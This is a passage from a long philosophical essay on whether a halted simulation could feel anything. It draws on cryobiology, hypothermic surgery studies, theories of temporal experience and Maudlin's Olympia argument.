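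Worms can survive far longer stops than these. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes a worm that revived after about 46,000 years in a gopher burrow 40 metres below the surface. The date comes from plant material in the burrow, so it applies to the worm only if the ground stayed frozen the whole time, which the researchers believe it did. The worm has since produced more than 100 generations of descendants in the laboratory.

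*C. elegans* shares some of this ability. Its dormant larvae die immediately if they are put straight into a freezer at −80 °C, and most dried larvae die within about ten days at room temperature. But when Shatilovich and colleagues prepared larvae in humid air, dried them and then froze them, survival had not measurably declined after 480 days, and the worms later had normal numbers of offspring. Nobody tested these larvae or the permafrost worm for memory. Their recovery shows only that enough of the nervous system still worked for them to live and reproduce.

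### Mouse brain tissue

For mammals, the best evidence comes from German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They cut slices of adult mouse brain, each a third of a millimetre thick and containing the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They soaked the slices in increasing concentrations of antifreeze chemicals and cooled them to −196 °C at about 130 degrees a second. The slices spent between ten minutes and seven days as glass, in which molecules no longer move around. After the team rewarmed the slices and washed out the chemicals, the neurons in them received spontaneous signals from one another as often as neurons in untreated slices did.

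The team also tested long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after rapid stimulation, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. At one connection, responses in the vitrified slices rose to 138 per cent of their earlier strength, compared with 158 per cent in untreated slices, a difference that was not statistically significant. At another, the vitrified slices showed the larger increase (148 per cent against 125). So the tissue could still strengthen its synapses in this way. It is unknown whether it had kept any old memories, because the team had not taught the mice anything they could later test for.

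German and colleagues then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them at −140 °C for one to eight days. About one attempt in three produced usable tissue. They examined this tissue in slices and did not revive any mice.

Few people would expect a slice of hippocampus to feel anything, even when fresh. But the experiment shows that neural activity can restart after every continuous process in the tissue has stopped, so the tissue keeps what it needs for activity even while it is inactive.

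This supports a distinction between a capacity for experience and an experience that is taking place. A worm in liquid nitrogen retains its memory of benzaldehyde in the sense that it will move towards the smell once warm, but while frozen it isn't smelling or moving. A vitrified brain might likewise keep everything it needs to feel while feeling nothing. The experiments cannot rule out that the preserved structure is itself enough for an experience, since that depends partly on whether experiences are events.

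### Patients with a flat EEG

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation completely. They cool the patient first, because a cold brain needs less oxygen. *Determination of brain temperatures for safe circulatory arrest during cardiovascular operation* describes 56 operations in which the circulation stopped for 14 to 109 minutes.

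Doctors can follow the effect on the brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG). *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* explains that electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed electrical effects of signals arriving at many neurons. A flat EEG therefore rules out widespread coordinated activity, but a small group of neurons deep in the brain could be active without showing up on the EEG.

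The EEG fades gradually as patients are cooled. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 109 patients. On average, an abnormal repeating pattern appeared at about 30 °C, bursts of activity separated by near-silence appeared at 24 °C, and the trace went flat at 18 °C. Patients varied so much that only a temperature below 12.5 °C, or more than 50 minutes of cooling, guaranteed a flat trace. *The human burst suppression electroencephalogram of deep hypothermia* (2015) also reports that suppression deepened steadily as eleven patients cooled.

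Two research groups have asked such patients, within days of surgery, what they remembered. For *Does Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest for Aortic Surgery Trigger Near-Death Experience?* (2021), Mauduit, Anselmi and colleagues interviewed 101 people several days after aortic surgery. Surgeons had stopped the circulation of 67 of them, for an average of 27 minutes at about 24 °C. The other 34 had similar operations under anaesthetic, but their circulation was not stopped. No one in either group remembered anything from while they were unconscious. But the team did not record EEGs, and in 21 of the 67 operations the surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain, so we can't tell how many of these patients' brains became electrically silent.

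*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) added a test in which, while the circulation was stopped, a tablet displayed an image and headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes. The team enrolled 36 patients and interviewed 35, none of whom recalled the image or the words. When asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients gave the right ones, but these fruits are so common that chance could explain it.

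Three patients did report memories from around the time of the operation. One recalled a conversation with God. Another remembered a nurse trying three times to take blood from his wrist, which the nurse said she had not done. The team could not establish when any of these memories had formed, and had no usable EEG from the three patients. In an earlier study by Beauregard and colleagues, which Ross and colleagues cite, about 9 per cent of the 70 people who answered questionnaires after such operations reported memories. They answered retrospectively, so their memories are no easier to date.

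Only nine patients in the study had usable EEGs. Six EEGs stayed flat while circulation was stopped, and three showed delta waves, the slow waves also seen in deep sleep. Ross and colleagues take these waves as a possible sign of consciousness. That reading is generous because delta waves are common in unconscious people. Those three EEGs were also flat in the five minutes before circulation stopped and the five minutes after it resumed. It would be odd for a cold brain to become active just when it lost its blood supply, so electrical interference may be a better explanation.

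### What a missing memory can show

A person who remembers nothing may have felt nothing, or may have felt something and forgotten it. In a study of 2,060 cardiac arrests, 39 per cent of the survivors who gave full interviews said they had been aware of something but could not recall any events. Sam Parnia, one of the researchers, suggests in Gulf Times' *Scientists study awareness after death* that people may have mental activity but lose the memory of it because of brain injury or sedatives. The survivors' brains may have stayed active during the arrest, because chest compressions push some blood to the brain.

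The less likely a person would have been to remember an experience, the less a missing memory counts against it. Suppose that all 67 patients whose circulation stopped had experiences during the stop, and that each independently had a one in ten chance of remembering. The probability that none would remember is then 0.9⁶⁷, or less than one in a thousand, so Mauduit and colleagues' result would be strong evidence against the supposition. If each chance were only one in a hundred, the probability would be 0.99⁶⁷, or about a half, and the same result would be weak evidence. Anaesthetics can block the formation of memories, so the true chance of remembering may be close to zero.

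Vitrified tissue cannot form memories, because forming a memory means changing the tissue, and nothing in it can change. A revived animal would therefore remember nothing from the interval, whether or not it had felt something. For the same reason, a simulation's later reports are useless as evidence about whether it was conscious during a pause.

### How a cold stop differs from a pause in a program

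A program can stop between updates and, if its full state is restored, continue exactly as it would have without the pause. Running it on a slower computer slows everything by the same amount, but cooling a brain stops different kinds of activity at different temperatures. These don't return in reverse order when the brain is rewarmed. In the second part of *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker and colleagues report that the brain's responses to stimulation came back first, then bursts of EEG activity, and finally the continuous EEG.

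The length of a stop also affects how a brain recovers, but it makes no difference to a program. Brain responses to stimulation tended to take longer to return in patients whose circulation had been stopped for longer, even in those with no later neurological problems.

Stopping living tissue also damages it. In the experiments by German and colleagues, vitrified slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh ones. The antifreeze chemicals caused most of that drop, since slices soaked in them but not vitrified used almost as little oxygen. Some neurons also needed a stronger current to fire. Worms have to prepare for a stop. The permafrost species raises its level of a protective sugar up to twentyfold before it dries out.

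For the question about experience, the most important difference between the frozen mouse slices and a paused simulation is what survives the stop. The slices resumed the same general kind of activity, but German and colleagues did not test whether any pattern of firing carried on from where it had stopped. A program's saved state includes every voltage and every spike in transit. Someone who thinks a frozen brain feels nothing could attribute this to the loss of these short-lived details. That explanation wouldn't work for a halted simulation, because it keeps all of them and lacks only the updates.

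### Does the same subject wake up?

Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that a complete shutdown of the brain ends the original stream of experience for good. On this view, if a patient's brain is completely shut down during an operation, the person who wakes up has the patient's memories and personality but is someone else.

For his argument, he imagines an exact copy of a brain, though he accepts that nobody could make one. Here, A is the original brain and C is its stream of experience.

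1. An exact copy, A′, would have its own stream of experience, C′, if someone activated it. C and C′ would belong to two different subjects, although no measurement could tell the brains apart.
2. Suppose a surgeon shuts down A while A′ is still inactive. There are now two inactive brains with no physical difference between them.
3. If the surgeon puts A′ in A's place and activates it, the resulting stream is C′.
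4. Since the two inactive brains are indistinguishable, restarting A is equivalent to making this swap.
5. So restarting A also produces a new stream, and C never returns.

The weak point is step 4. Keeping a coin is not the same as exchanging it for an indistinguishable one. According to step 1, C and C′ are different even though the brains have the same structure, so structure alone can't determine whose experience it is. The obvious candidate for the difference is that they come from different pieces of matter. But then restarting A restarts the same brain that C came from, and there is no reason to expect a new stream.

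Solé concludes that a self survives only if its stream is never interrupted, so he could reply that the continuity of the stream itself is what matters. But that reply would assume what the argument was meant to prove.

Solé's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with ordinary gaps in experience. The 34 patients whom Mauduit and colleagues studied as a comparison group spent an average of 12 hours under general anaesthetic and remembered nothing of it. If they felt nothing in that time, their streams of experience were interrupted, and on this view each patient ceased to exist and was replaced by someone else. Almost nobody believes that. Solé can reply that an anaesthetised brain remains active, whereas his argument concerns a complete shutdown and leaves open what smaller reductions in activity would do. But he then has to explain how brain activity without experience can keep a stream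 of experience going.

The comparison with anaesthesia does not refute the claim that a gap in experience ends a self, but it shows that the claim is hard to limit to frozen brains. A defender could accept that anaesthesia ends selves, or suggest that the patients had experiences they forgot, so there was no gap. Limiting the claim to paused simulations is even harder, because even an unpaused run has a short gap after every update.

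Whether the same subject wakes up is a separate question from whether anything is felt during the stop. Solé assumes, without arguing for it, that there is no conscious experience without brain activity. If he is right about identity, a new subject tastes the sugar when the fly simulation resumes, and if he is wrong, the same subject tastes it before and after the pause. Both possibilities are compatible with the halted simulation feeling something or nothing.

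## Is an experience something that happens or a state that can be held?

An argument that doesn't depend on how brains work supports something close to Solé's assumption that experience needs brain activity. In an online discussion about simulated minds, one participant compared consciousness to running. If someone pauses a simulation of a running robot, the robot may freeze in mid-stride, but it is no longer running. On this view, consciousness is also something a system does, so it stops when the program stops.

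Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experiences are occurrences. They happen, as runs and conversations do.
2. An occurrence of this kind needs something to be going on for as long as it lasts.
3. In a halted simulation, nothing relevant is going on.
4. So a halted simulation has no experience.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the halted fly feels something has to reject one of them. The comparison with the robot doesn't settle whether the premises are true, because running is by definition a movement of the legs, and it is an open question whether pain or sweetness is also by definition something that happens.

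### States and occurrences

A state can last while nothing happens. A vase on a shelf is still fragile, and a sleeping woman still knows French. All of her knowledge of French is present at any moment of the night. A run, by contrast, has parts that follow one another, so at any moment during it only some of it has taken place.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy held that experience is something that happens. Barry Dainton quotes him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) as saying that even an experience that doesn't change is "constantly renewed", with a new stretch of it happening all the time. Matthew Soteriou develops this idea, accepting that a person can be in a certain conscious state at exactly noon, but he thinks this depends on what state she is in over an interval that includes noon. Similarly, a car has a speed at noon only because it is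 moving over a period that includes noon.

A file that stores the paused robot would include the speed of each leg, because the program needs those numbers to continue, but the legs aren't moving during the pause. If Soteriou is right, storing a pain likewise doesn't mean that any pain is occurring.

Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, disputes part of this account. She doubts that anything could be both a state and an occurrence, as Soteriou thinks some mental states are, and argues that we can explain experience without such a category. Her objection doesn't support the claim that the halted fly is conscious, because she still accepts that conscious episodes happen. The account may also not apply to all of mental life. In a draft titled *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*, Soteriou contrasts William James's image of consciousness as a stream with Peter Geach's view that thought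 is discontinuous, and agrees with Geach that thoughts don't unfold in time as perceptions do. This limit doesn't affect the case of a fly tasting sugar, because tasting is a kind of perception.

According to *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2018), philosophers agree almost universally that experiences are like processes. *Material constitution, the neuroscience of consciousness, and the temporality of experience* (2015) applies this view to brain research, arguing that brain states and the experiences that go with them must both be events that extend over time.

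This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on what people notice about their own experience, and their brains are active whenever they notice anything. If an experience could be held completely still, no one could notice it at the time or remember it afterwards.

### An unchanging pain

Some experiences hardly seem to change. Suppose a dull ache stays in the same place at the same strength for ten seconds. It isn't obvious why anything has to happen for the ache to continue. O'Shaughnessy would say that it is renewed from moment to moment, but a renewed ache would feel the same as one that simply lasts.

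*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews studies in which electrodes recorded directly from people's brains. When people look at a clearly visible image, activity in regions on the underside of the brain continues for about as long as the visual experience does, while regions at the front mostly respond briefly when the image appears. The review concludes that the regions further back do most of the encoding of what a person sees. If this is right, a living brain sustains an unchanging visual experience by staying active, and a steady ache may work the same way.

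But this doesn't show that the experience consists of the activity. Someone holding a bucket at arm's length has to keep their muscles working, but a hook can hold the same bucket without any activity. A steady violin note also seems unchanging, but it is a vibration, so nothing can hold it once the vibration stops. If pain is like the bucket, a computer's memory might hold it while the simulation is paused, but if pain is like the note, it ends when the activity does.

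The recordings fit both possibilities. To tell them apart, we would need a case in which the activity stops but the detailed state remains. A halted simulation is such a case, but we can't learn from its later reports what it felt while halted.

### Does refreshing the memory count as activity?

When the paused simulation stays in a computer's main memory, the chip keeps refreshing the numbers that describe the fly's pain, so this is the case where the claim that nothing relevant is happening is hardest to defend.

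Refreshing memory probably should not count as the right kind of activity. The chip refreshes all stored data in the same way, whether it is a tax return or a simulated fly. It restores each bit using only that bit's own value, not the connections between neurons. The simulation could also run on memory that needs no refreshing, so if refreshing were enough for pain, an engineer could end the pain by moving the same numbers to that kind of chip.

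A neuron like those in the earlier two-neuron example shows what is missing. At each step it loses half its voltage and adds its input. If the input is always 4, a neuron at 8 stays at 8, since half of 8 plus 4 is 8. A memory chip that refreshes the number also keeps it at 8. In symbols, the running program computes

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)/2 + *i*(*t*),

while the chip only makes *x*(*t* + 1) equal to *x*(*t*). The results differ once the input rises to 6. The running neuron then reaches 10 and fires, whereas the chip writes 8 again.

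As long as the input stays at 4, then, running the program and refreshing its memory produce the same series of numbers. The hardware does different things, because only the running machine halves and adds. But the difference that seems to matter is that the running neuron would have responded to a stronger input. The activity thesis and the philosopher Tim Maudlin's argument about idle machinery both concern whether that ability can matter to experience when no stronger input comes.

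Even while a simulation is running, most of it is idle at any moment. If an ordinary processor updated the neurons in the boat.horse simulation one at a time, it would spend only about 2.5 nanoseconds of each 0.4-millisecond update on any one neuron.

Usually it doesn't matter how we describe such gaps. If a computer calculates digits of pi for five seconds, stops for one, and calculates for another five, we can say the job took ten seconds or eleven. The choice seems to matter with pain, because we want to know whether anything hurt during the sixth second. People who accept the argument from occurrence could say that a running simulation feels things only intermittently, or that an experience depends on a whole stretch of activity and short gaps don't interrupt it. If they say the second, they have to say how long a gap can be, and it is hard to see why they would allow one that lasts a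 year.

### Three accounts of how experience relates to time

Whether a simulation could feel anything at a frozen instant also depends on whether an experience can fit into an instant. We seem to hear one note follow another, which suggests that our awareness spans some time. Yet we also seem to be aware only of the present, which strictly speaking has no length. Dainton sorts the solutions to this puzzle into three models.

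On the **cinematic** model, consciousness is a rapid series of still snapshots, like the frames of a film. Philippe Chuard, who defends this view, thinks we never directly perceive change and only seem to. Dainton imagines five people beside a tennis court who each open their eyes for a moment, one after another. Between them they get five glimpses of the game, but none of them sees the ball move. Dainton objects that our own experience is nothing like this. Chuard can reply that one person's snapshots come with memories of the earlier ones, though remembering where a ball was seems different from seeing it move.

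A simulation frozen at one instant might have a single snapshot of experience, if its state at that instant is enough for one. In that case, the simulated fly would taste sugar at a certain strength without any sense that the taste was growing or fading.

Some philosophers think that a snapshot could even include motion. People who stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank beside it see the bank flow upwards without changing position, so the brain may be able to mark a still image as moving. In that case, a paused simulation could have an experience of motion. McKenna objects that even this illusion has to last for some time. A paused simulation would meet that condition only if the experience lasts as long as the stored state, which is the point in dispute.

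The **retentional** model also makes experiences momentary, or nearly so, but each one represents a short stretch of time. In Edmund Husserl's version, someone who hears a melody is simultaneously aware of the present note, the notes that have just sounded, and what may come next. Many defenders point out that a representation need not resemble what it represents. A brief brain state might represent a second of music, just as a single page can describe a long war.

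This model best supports the idea that a frozen simulation could have a rich experience, because a saved state can contain traces of the recent past along with the present. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, the quantity *g* holds a trace of recent signals, but less than 0.01% of that trace remains after 50 milliseconds. A richer simulation could keep longer traces. While paused, it might experience sweetness as growing stronger, even though nothing in it was changing.

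But an experience that is "momentary" in this sense may still take some time. Geoff Lee defends a version of the model in which each experience is a brief neural process. Galen Strawson, whom Dainton quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, assumes that experience "takes time", however little. On the cinematic side, Tononi and Koch say each snapshot lasts around a hundred milliseconds in humans. That would be a thousand updates in the boat.horse simulation, so a state frozen between two of them might contain no complete experience.

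On the **extensional** model, which Dainton prefers, experiences themselves stretch over time. A person who hears *do* followed by *re* has one experience with an earlier part and a later part. Neighbouring experiences overlap, so *re* can belong to both *do–re* and *re–mi*, though the person hears it only once. On this model, a frozen instant contains no experience, just as it contains no melody, which gives the argument from occurrence its clearest support.

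However, a pause in the middle of an experience is a problem for the model. Suppose a simulated person's experience of two notes covers 300 milliseconds of simulated time, and someone pauses the program for a year after the first 150. The person's later states are the same as in an unbroken run. Either the person has one experience whose halves are a year apart, or the pause has split it into two shorter experiences that the person would report as one.

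Ian Phillips's version of the model makes this harder to accept. He argues that experience cannot seem, on careful reflection, to have a temporal order or duration that it doesn't have. The simulated person would judge that the notes followed each other without a gap. If Phillips is right, either the relevant time is simulated time, in which there was no gap, or the program never had an experience of this kind.

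### Does perception come in separate moments?

Experiments might show whether human experience has gaps like those in a simulation. According to VanRullen (2016), discrete perception would mean that events fall into separate periods "with nothing in-between". If human experience were like this, a simulation that felt things only intermittently would be less strange.

In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) argue that conscious perception occurs in separate moments. Their main evidence comes from an earlier experiment with verniers, pairs of upright bars with one bar above the other and slightly to one side. The experimenters showed two verniers with opposite offsets, one after the other, in 60 milliseconds altogether. People saw a single vernier that combined the two offsets. But a magnetic pulse to the back of the head could change which offset dominated, even up to 400 milliseconds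 after the verniers. Herzog and colleagues infer that the brain was still combining the images at that point and that people saw the result only later.

They propose that perception has two stages. The brain first analyses what the eyes take in, unconsciously and in fine detail. When it has finished, all the features become conscious at once, including the duration of an event, which the brain encodes as a kind of label. A person can therefore perceive that a flash lasted 50 milliseconds without experiencing it for 50 milliseconds.

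The relevant question for a paused simulation is what happens between one percept and the next. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether a percept stays constant until the next one replaces it or lasts only a moment, with no perception in between. Their diagram shows momentary percepts, but they also compare a percept to the display of a digital watch, which stays the same for a minute. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because people can report only the finished result.

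If percepts stay constant, human experience might include states that are held for a few hundred milliseconds. But the brain would be working on the next percept in the meantime, much as the watch keeps counting while its display stays the same. In a halted simulation, that work has stopped.

Herzog and colleagues suggest that a percept arises when the brain settles into an attractor, a pattern of activity that nearby patterns tend to move towards. Reaching the attractor might set off a signal that makes the contents conscious, but a halted simulation can't send that signal. Or the attractor might itself be the conscious state, which seems more like something a computer could hold. But a pattern counts as an attractor only because of how the system changes from nearby patterns, and a halted system doesn't change until someone resumes it.

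Critics doubt that perception is discrete at all. *In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) points out that the brain could combine information over a window that slides forward continuously. The paper uses recordings from a monkey's visual cortex to estimate how quickly its activity could switch between states. The activity could switch cleanly twice a second, but at 20 switches a second the changes blurred together. The estimate assumes that the cortex responds in a fairly simple, linear way, which the paper acknowledges may be wrong.

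They also argue that a percept is the whole process of passing through successive brain states, not the final state. A paused simulation would then be stopped partway through that process, without a complete percept. They add that if a single unchanging brain state could produce the experience of a moving disc, the experience would change while the brain did not, violating supervenience. A defender of the retentional model would answer that a state can represent change without changing. The supervenience objection also doesn't apply to a steady pain, because that experience isn't supposed to change.

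Peter White objects to the idea that each moment has a fixed length. In a letter to *Inference* (2022), he takes 370 milliseconds as the best estimate from the vernier experiments and compares it with other studies, in which people could combine the letters of a word over 80 milliseconds, parts of a square over 240, and the dots of a letter over as much as 500. He concludes that different processes finish at different times and add their results to consciousness separately.

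*Conscious active inference II*, which defends a quantum theory of consciousness, replies that a sliding window can't explain why a later image sometimes prevents people from seeing an earlier one. But this objection holds only if the window releases each image immediately. Fekete and colleagues cite a model in which the release is delayed by about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for a later image to interfere.

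Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded EEGs from 18 people as they watched streams of lines. Some lines had offsets that the viewers could not tell apart. An early pattern at the back of the head, about 200 milliseconds after the first offset, reflected the separate offsets. A later pattern, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds, corresponded to what people reported seeing. This is good evidence that conscious perception can lag well behind the stimulus. It doesn't show that people feel nothing between percepts, or that an experience could continue if all brain activity stopped.

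### A simulation halted in pain for a year

Suppose a future fly simulation feels pain while it runs. Something injures the simulated body, and the fly is in pain for one second. The operator then halts the program for a year. When it resumes, the pain lasts another second and fades. If the program otherwise runs in real time, there are three answers to how much pain there was.

| During the halt | What this answer assumes | Total duration of pain |
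|---|---|---|
| A year of pain | The stored state is enough for pain, and the pain lasts as long as the state does | 31,536,002 seconds |
| An instant of pain | A momentary state is enough for pain, but storing it for longer adds nothing | 2 seconds |
| No pain | Pain is an occurrence and needs relevant activity to continue | 2 seconds |

Someone could reach the first answer by denying that pain is something that happens, or by holding that it can happen without any activity. Integrated information theory doesn't support this answer for a program on an ordinary computer, though it might seem to. They could also count the refreshing of memory as the right kind of activity, but then the pain would stop if the operator moved the program to a disk.

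Even if the pain did last for a year, it would not seem that long to the fly. The fly's state would contain no record of the passing months, so the fly could not grow tired of the pain or dread its return. If Herzog and colleagues are right about duration labels, the pain would always seem to have lasted about a second. This removes some of what makes a long illness terrible, but not necessarily the pain itself.

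The pain might last only an instant, for either of two reasons. The last update before the halt might produce an experience that ends as soon as it occurs, or experiences might belong only to simulated time, in which the whole year is a single point. Both possibilities fit the cinematic and retentional models, provided that an experience can occur at an instant. Because an instant has no duration, the total amount of pain is the same as if nothing hurt during the halt. The operator therefore mainly needs to know whether the halt adds a year of pain or none.

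The extensional model implies that there is no pain during the halt, and so does any view on which even the briefest experience requires some activity. This is the most likely of the three answers. In the recordings from people's brains, lasting experiences go with lasting activity, and no known case shows an experience continuing after all the activity that sustained it has stopped. But these brains can't hold their detailed state without activity, so the recordings can't rule out that a computer could hold a pain while inactive.

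An operator who intends to resume the simulation doesn't have to settle the question. The operator can let the program run for one more second, until the pain has faded, and pause it then. The fly would have felt that second of pain anyway, once the simulation resumed.

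## Can machinery that does nothing make a difference to experience?

An operator who lets the pain fade before pausing avoids a decision, but a puzzle about the running program remains. The program seemed to differ from a chip refreshing its memory in how it would have responded to a stronger input. It is hard to see how a response that never happens could determine whether the fly feels anything.

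In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) uses this difficulty to argue against all computational theories of consciousness. He describes an imaginary machine, Olympia, most of whose parts stand still while it runs. Those parts are stopped computers, so the argument bears directly on paused simulations.

### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin's machines are Turing machines, idealised computers that work on a tape of addresses, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step the machine reads the symbol at one address, may change it, moves to another address and enters a new internal state. A machine table lists what the machine would do in every state for every symbol, much as the update rule δ does for a fly simulation.

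Take a toothache as the experience in question. Maudlin discusses three claims about it:

1. Sufficiency: there is a program, a starting tape and a sequence of states such that any machine that runs the program on that tape through that sequence has the toothache while the computation takes place.
2. Necessity: nothing can have the toothache unless it can be described as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
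3. The activity thesis: what a system experiences during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period.

He thinks computationalists must claim that the right kind of computation is both sufficient and necessary for consciousness. Sufficiency is central to their theory. If computation weren't necessary, something with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, so computation would not be what matters.

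His case for the activity thesis (he calls it the supervenience thesis) starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam had a toothache at 12:05, the natural explanation is that something was happening in his brain at 12:05. Stimulating a brain area also produces an experience at the time of the stimulation. If the thesis is true, placing an object near a system can't create or remove a toothache when the object never moves and never affects the system.

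### Klara and the armature

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara that runs the program in the normal way. Klara can be made of anything, and Maudlin pictures clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, with a row of water troughs as its tape. Each trough stores one bit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and changes the bit by filling or draining the trough.

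Maudlin can alter the tape in two ways without changing the computation. He can put the troughs in any order, as long as Klara has a map of their new positions. He can also give one address two troughs, if a pipe between them keeps their water levels equal. He uses these alterations to lay out the troughs in the order Klara will visit them on one particular run.

Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, illustrates this with a run that begins as follows:

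| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | S0 | S8 | S7 | S7 | S3 | S2 |
| Address visited | t0 | t1 | t2 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
| Trough in the new row | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| Pipe to | – | 4th | 5th | 2nd | 3rd | – |

On the rearranged tape, Klara's read/write head moves along the row from left to right, but Klara still computes every move. Maudlin then replaces Klara with an armature, a mechanical arm that carries a hose along the row. The armature knocks a rod to open the drain of each trough that Klara would have emptied, and the hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled. Troughs that Klara would have left unchanged have no rod, and a barrier keeps the water out.

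The armature makes the same changes as Klara, in the same order. But it would have gone through the same motions whatever the troughs contained. If it computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input. A computationalist who accepts the necessity claim therefore has to say that the armature has no toothache.

### Olympia

The armature cannot act differently when the tape is different. Maudlin adds parts that give it this ability but do nothing during the run in question.

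He attaches a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the water level that the trough should have when the armature arrives, and releases it as the armature passes. If the level is as expected, the float stays where it is. Otherwise it rises or falls.

He also makes many copies of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at one step of the run. A chain connects the block to the float at the matching trough. If the float moves, the chain pulls the block out and that copy of Klara takes over, while another chain stops the armature. One more copy starts if the armature reaches the end of the row. He calls the whole apparatus Olympia.

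Olympia counts as being in a state if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is passing the trough where Klara would have been in that state. By this definition, Olympia follows the machine table whatever is on the tape, so it runs the program.

When Olympia runs on the original tape, the sufficiency claim implies that it has a toothache. But only the armature and the latches move during the run. The gears of the blocked copies are still and the chains are slack. If the activity thesis is true, the toothache can depend only on what the armature and latches do. The armature would do the same if someone removed the copies, but without them it performs no nontrivial computation, so the necessity claim implies that it has no toothache. At least one of the three claims must be false.

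If each of the 10,000 updates in one second of the boat.horse simulation counts as a step, building an Olympia for the simulated fly would require 10,002 halted copies of the simulation and a simple device that writes prerecorded numbers.

### A second block and a rusting chain

Removing so much clockwork might seem bound to change the physical activity somewhere. Maudlin therefore describes two much smaller changes.

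In one, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the stopped gears of each copy of Klara, without letting it touch them. If the wooden block came out, the gears would now jam against the metal. None of the copies could take over, so Olympia no longer runs the program and, according to computationalism, no longer has the toothache. But on this run no block comes out, so nothing touches the metal.

In the other, Olympia repeats the run many times while the chains rust. At some point they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled on them. Nothing else changes at that moment. The computationalist has to say that the toothache, which occurred on every earlier run, no longer occurs.

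An ordinary program can have a fault like this. In the earlier two-neuron example, neither neuron reaches the threshold at step 1, so the computer doesn't use the instructions for firing. Suppose a programmer corrupts those instructions before step 1 and repairs them before step 2. The voltages still come out as 9 and 4. But while the fault lasts, it is false that neuron A would have fired if its input had been 8 instead of 6.

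Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a change in what would have happened is not itself a change in physical activity. If the ball always starts in the same way, it always takes the same path. Removing pins that it never comes near changes where it would have gone after a different start, but not its actual path or how a physicist would explain that path.

He then applies the point to brains. In his example, recordings show every neuron in someone's brain firing in exactly the same pattern on two occasions, but between the two, a surgeon cut a synapse that played no part in the activity. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience both times, but a computationalist would have to consider that the person might have been unconscious the second time.

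Rejecting these intuitions also weakens an argument for substrate independence. The imagined brain with electronic neurons persuades people because it seems absurd that experience would vanish while the pattern of signals stays the same. But as Maudlin points out, if a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, we can't be sure what replacing a neuron would do.

### Each blocked copy is a halted computer

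A blocked copy of Klara holds the whole state that Klara would have had at one step, but the block prevents it from moving to the next. A saved fly simulation also holds a whole state without moving to the next. Maudlin compares the copies to the still frames of a film, which the moving armature brings to life one after another.

A computationalist could give up the activity thesis and say that the blocked copies help to make Olympia conscious. But if stopped machinery can contribute to a toothache, perhaps it can also feel a toothache by itself, without the armature. A halted fly simulation might then feel something too.

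This doesn't follow, because an experience could require both an event and a background that stays still. In chess, moving a rook can deliver checkmate only because of where the other pieces stand. Those pieces do nothing during the move, but their positions don't produce checkmate without it. Similarly, the sufficiency claim covers only the time in which the computation takes place, so it gives no reason to expect a toothache in a row of blocked copies with no armature running.

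The necessity claim goes further by requiring a system that is *performing* a computation, which a halted simulation is not. A computationalist can therefore deny that the halted fly feels anything without relying on the activity thesis. But this denial depends on when a computation counts as taking place. A year-long halt in the middle of a run still falls between the run's first and last steps, and Maudlin himself imagines a machine that takes one step every thousand years.

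The chess comparison has a weakness, because a move is checkmate under rules that people invented, and those rules can refer to anything on the board. A toothache doesn't seem to depend on its surroundings in that way. Also, the event in Olympia's case is only an arm passing over some troughs. If this completes a toothache when the clockwork is connected, then nearly everything that makes the experience a toothache lies in parts that don't move. Anyone who accepts that needs to explain why the small remaining contribution has to be a movement.

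If we keep the activity thesis, we can answer more quickly that the halted fly has no experience, because nothing relevant is happening in it. But the thesis also implies that Olympia and the bare armature feel the same. Either the armature has a toothache without running the program, so running it isn't necessary, or Olympia runs the program and has no toothache, so running it isn't sufficient. A computationalist who says that the paused fly feels nothing *because nothing is happening* therefore has trouble explaining why the running fly feels something.

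### What a halted program would have done

One way to avoid attributing experiences to the halted fly is to look more closely at what it could do. Truths about what would have happened in other circumstances are called counterfactuals, and the two-neuron program shows which of them remain true during a halt. After step 2, neuron A is at 0, B is at 2, and a spike is on its way to B. If nothing is altered, A reaches 6 at step 3, and B reaches 11 and fires.

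| Suppose that… | Running | Halted and left alone | Halted, then resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's outside input is 12 instead of 6 | A reaches 12 and fires | A stays at 0 | A reaches 12 and fires |
| B's stored voltage is −2 instead of 2 | B reaches 9 and stays silent | B stays at −2 | B reaches 9 and stays silent |
| the spike is missing | B reaches 1 and stays silent | B stays at 2 | B reaches 1 and stays silent |

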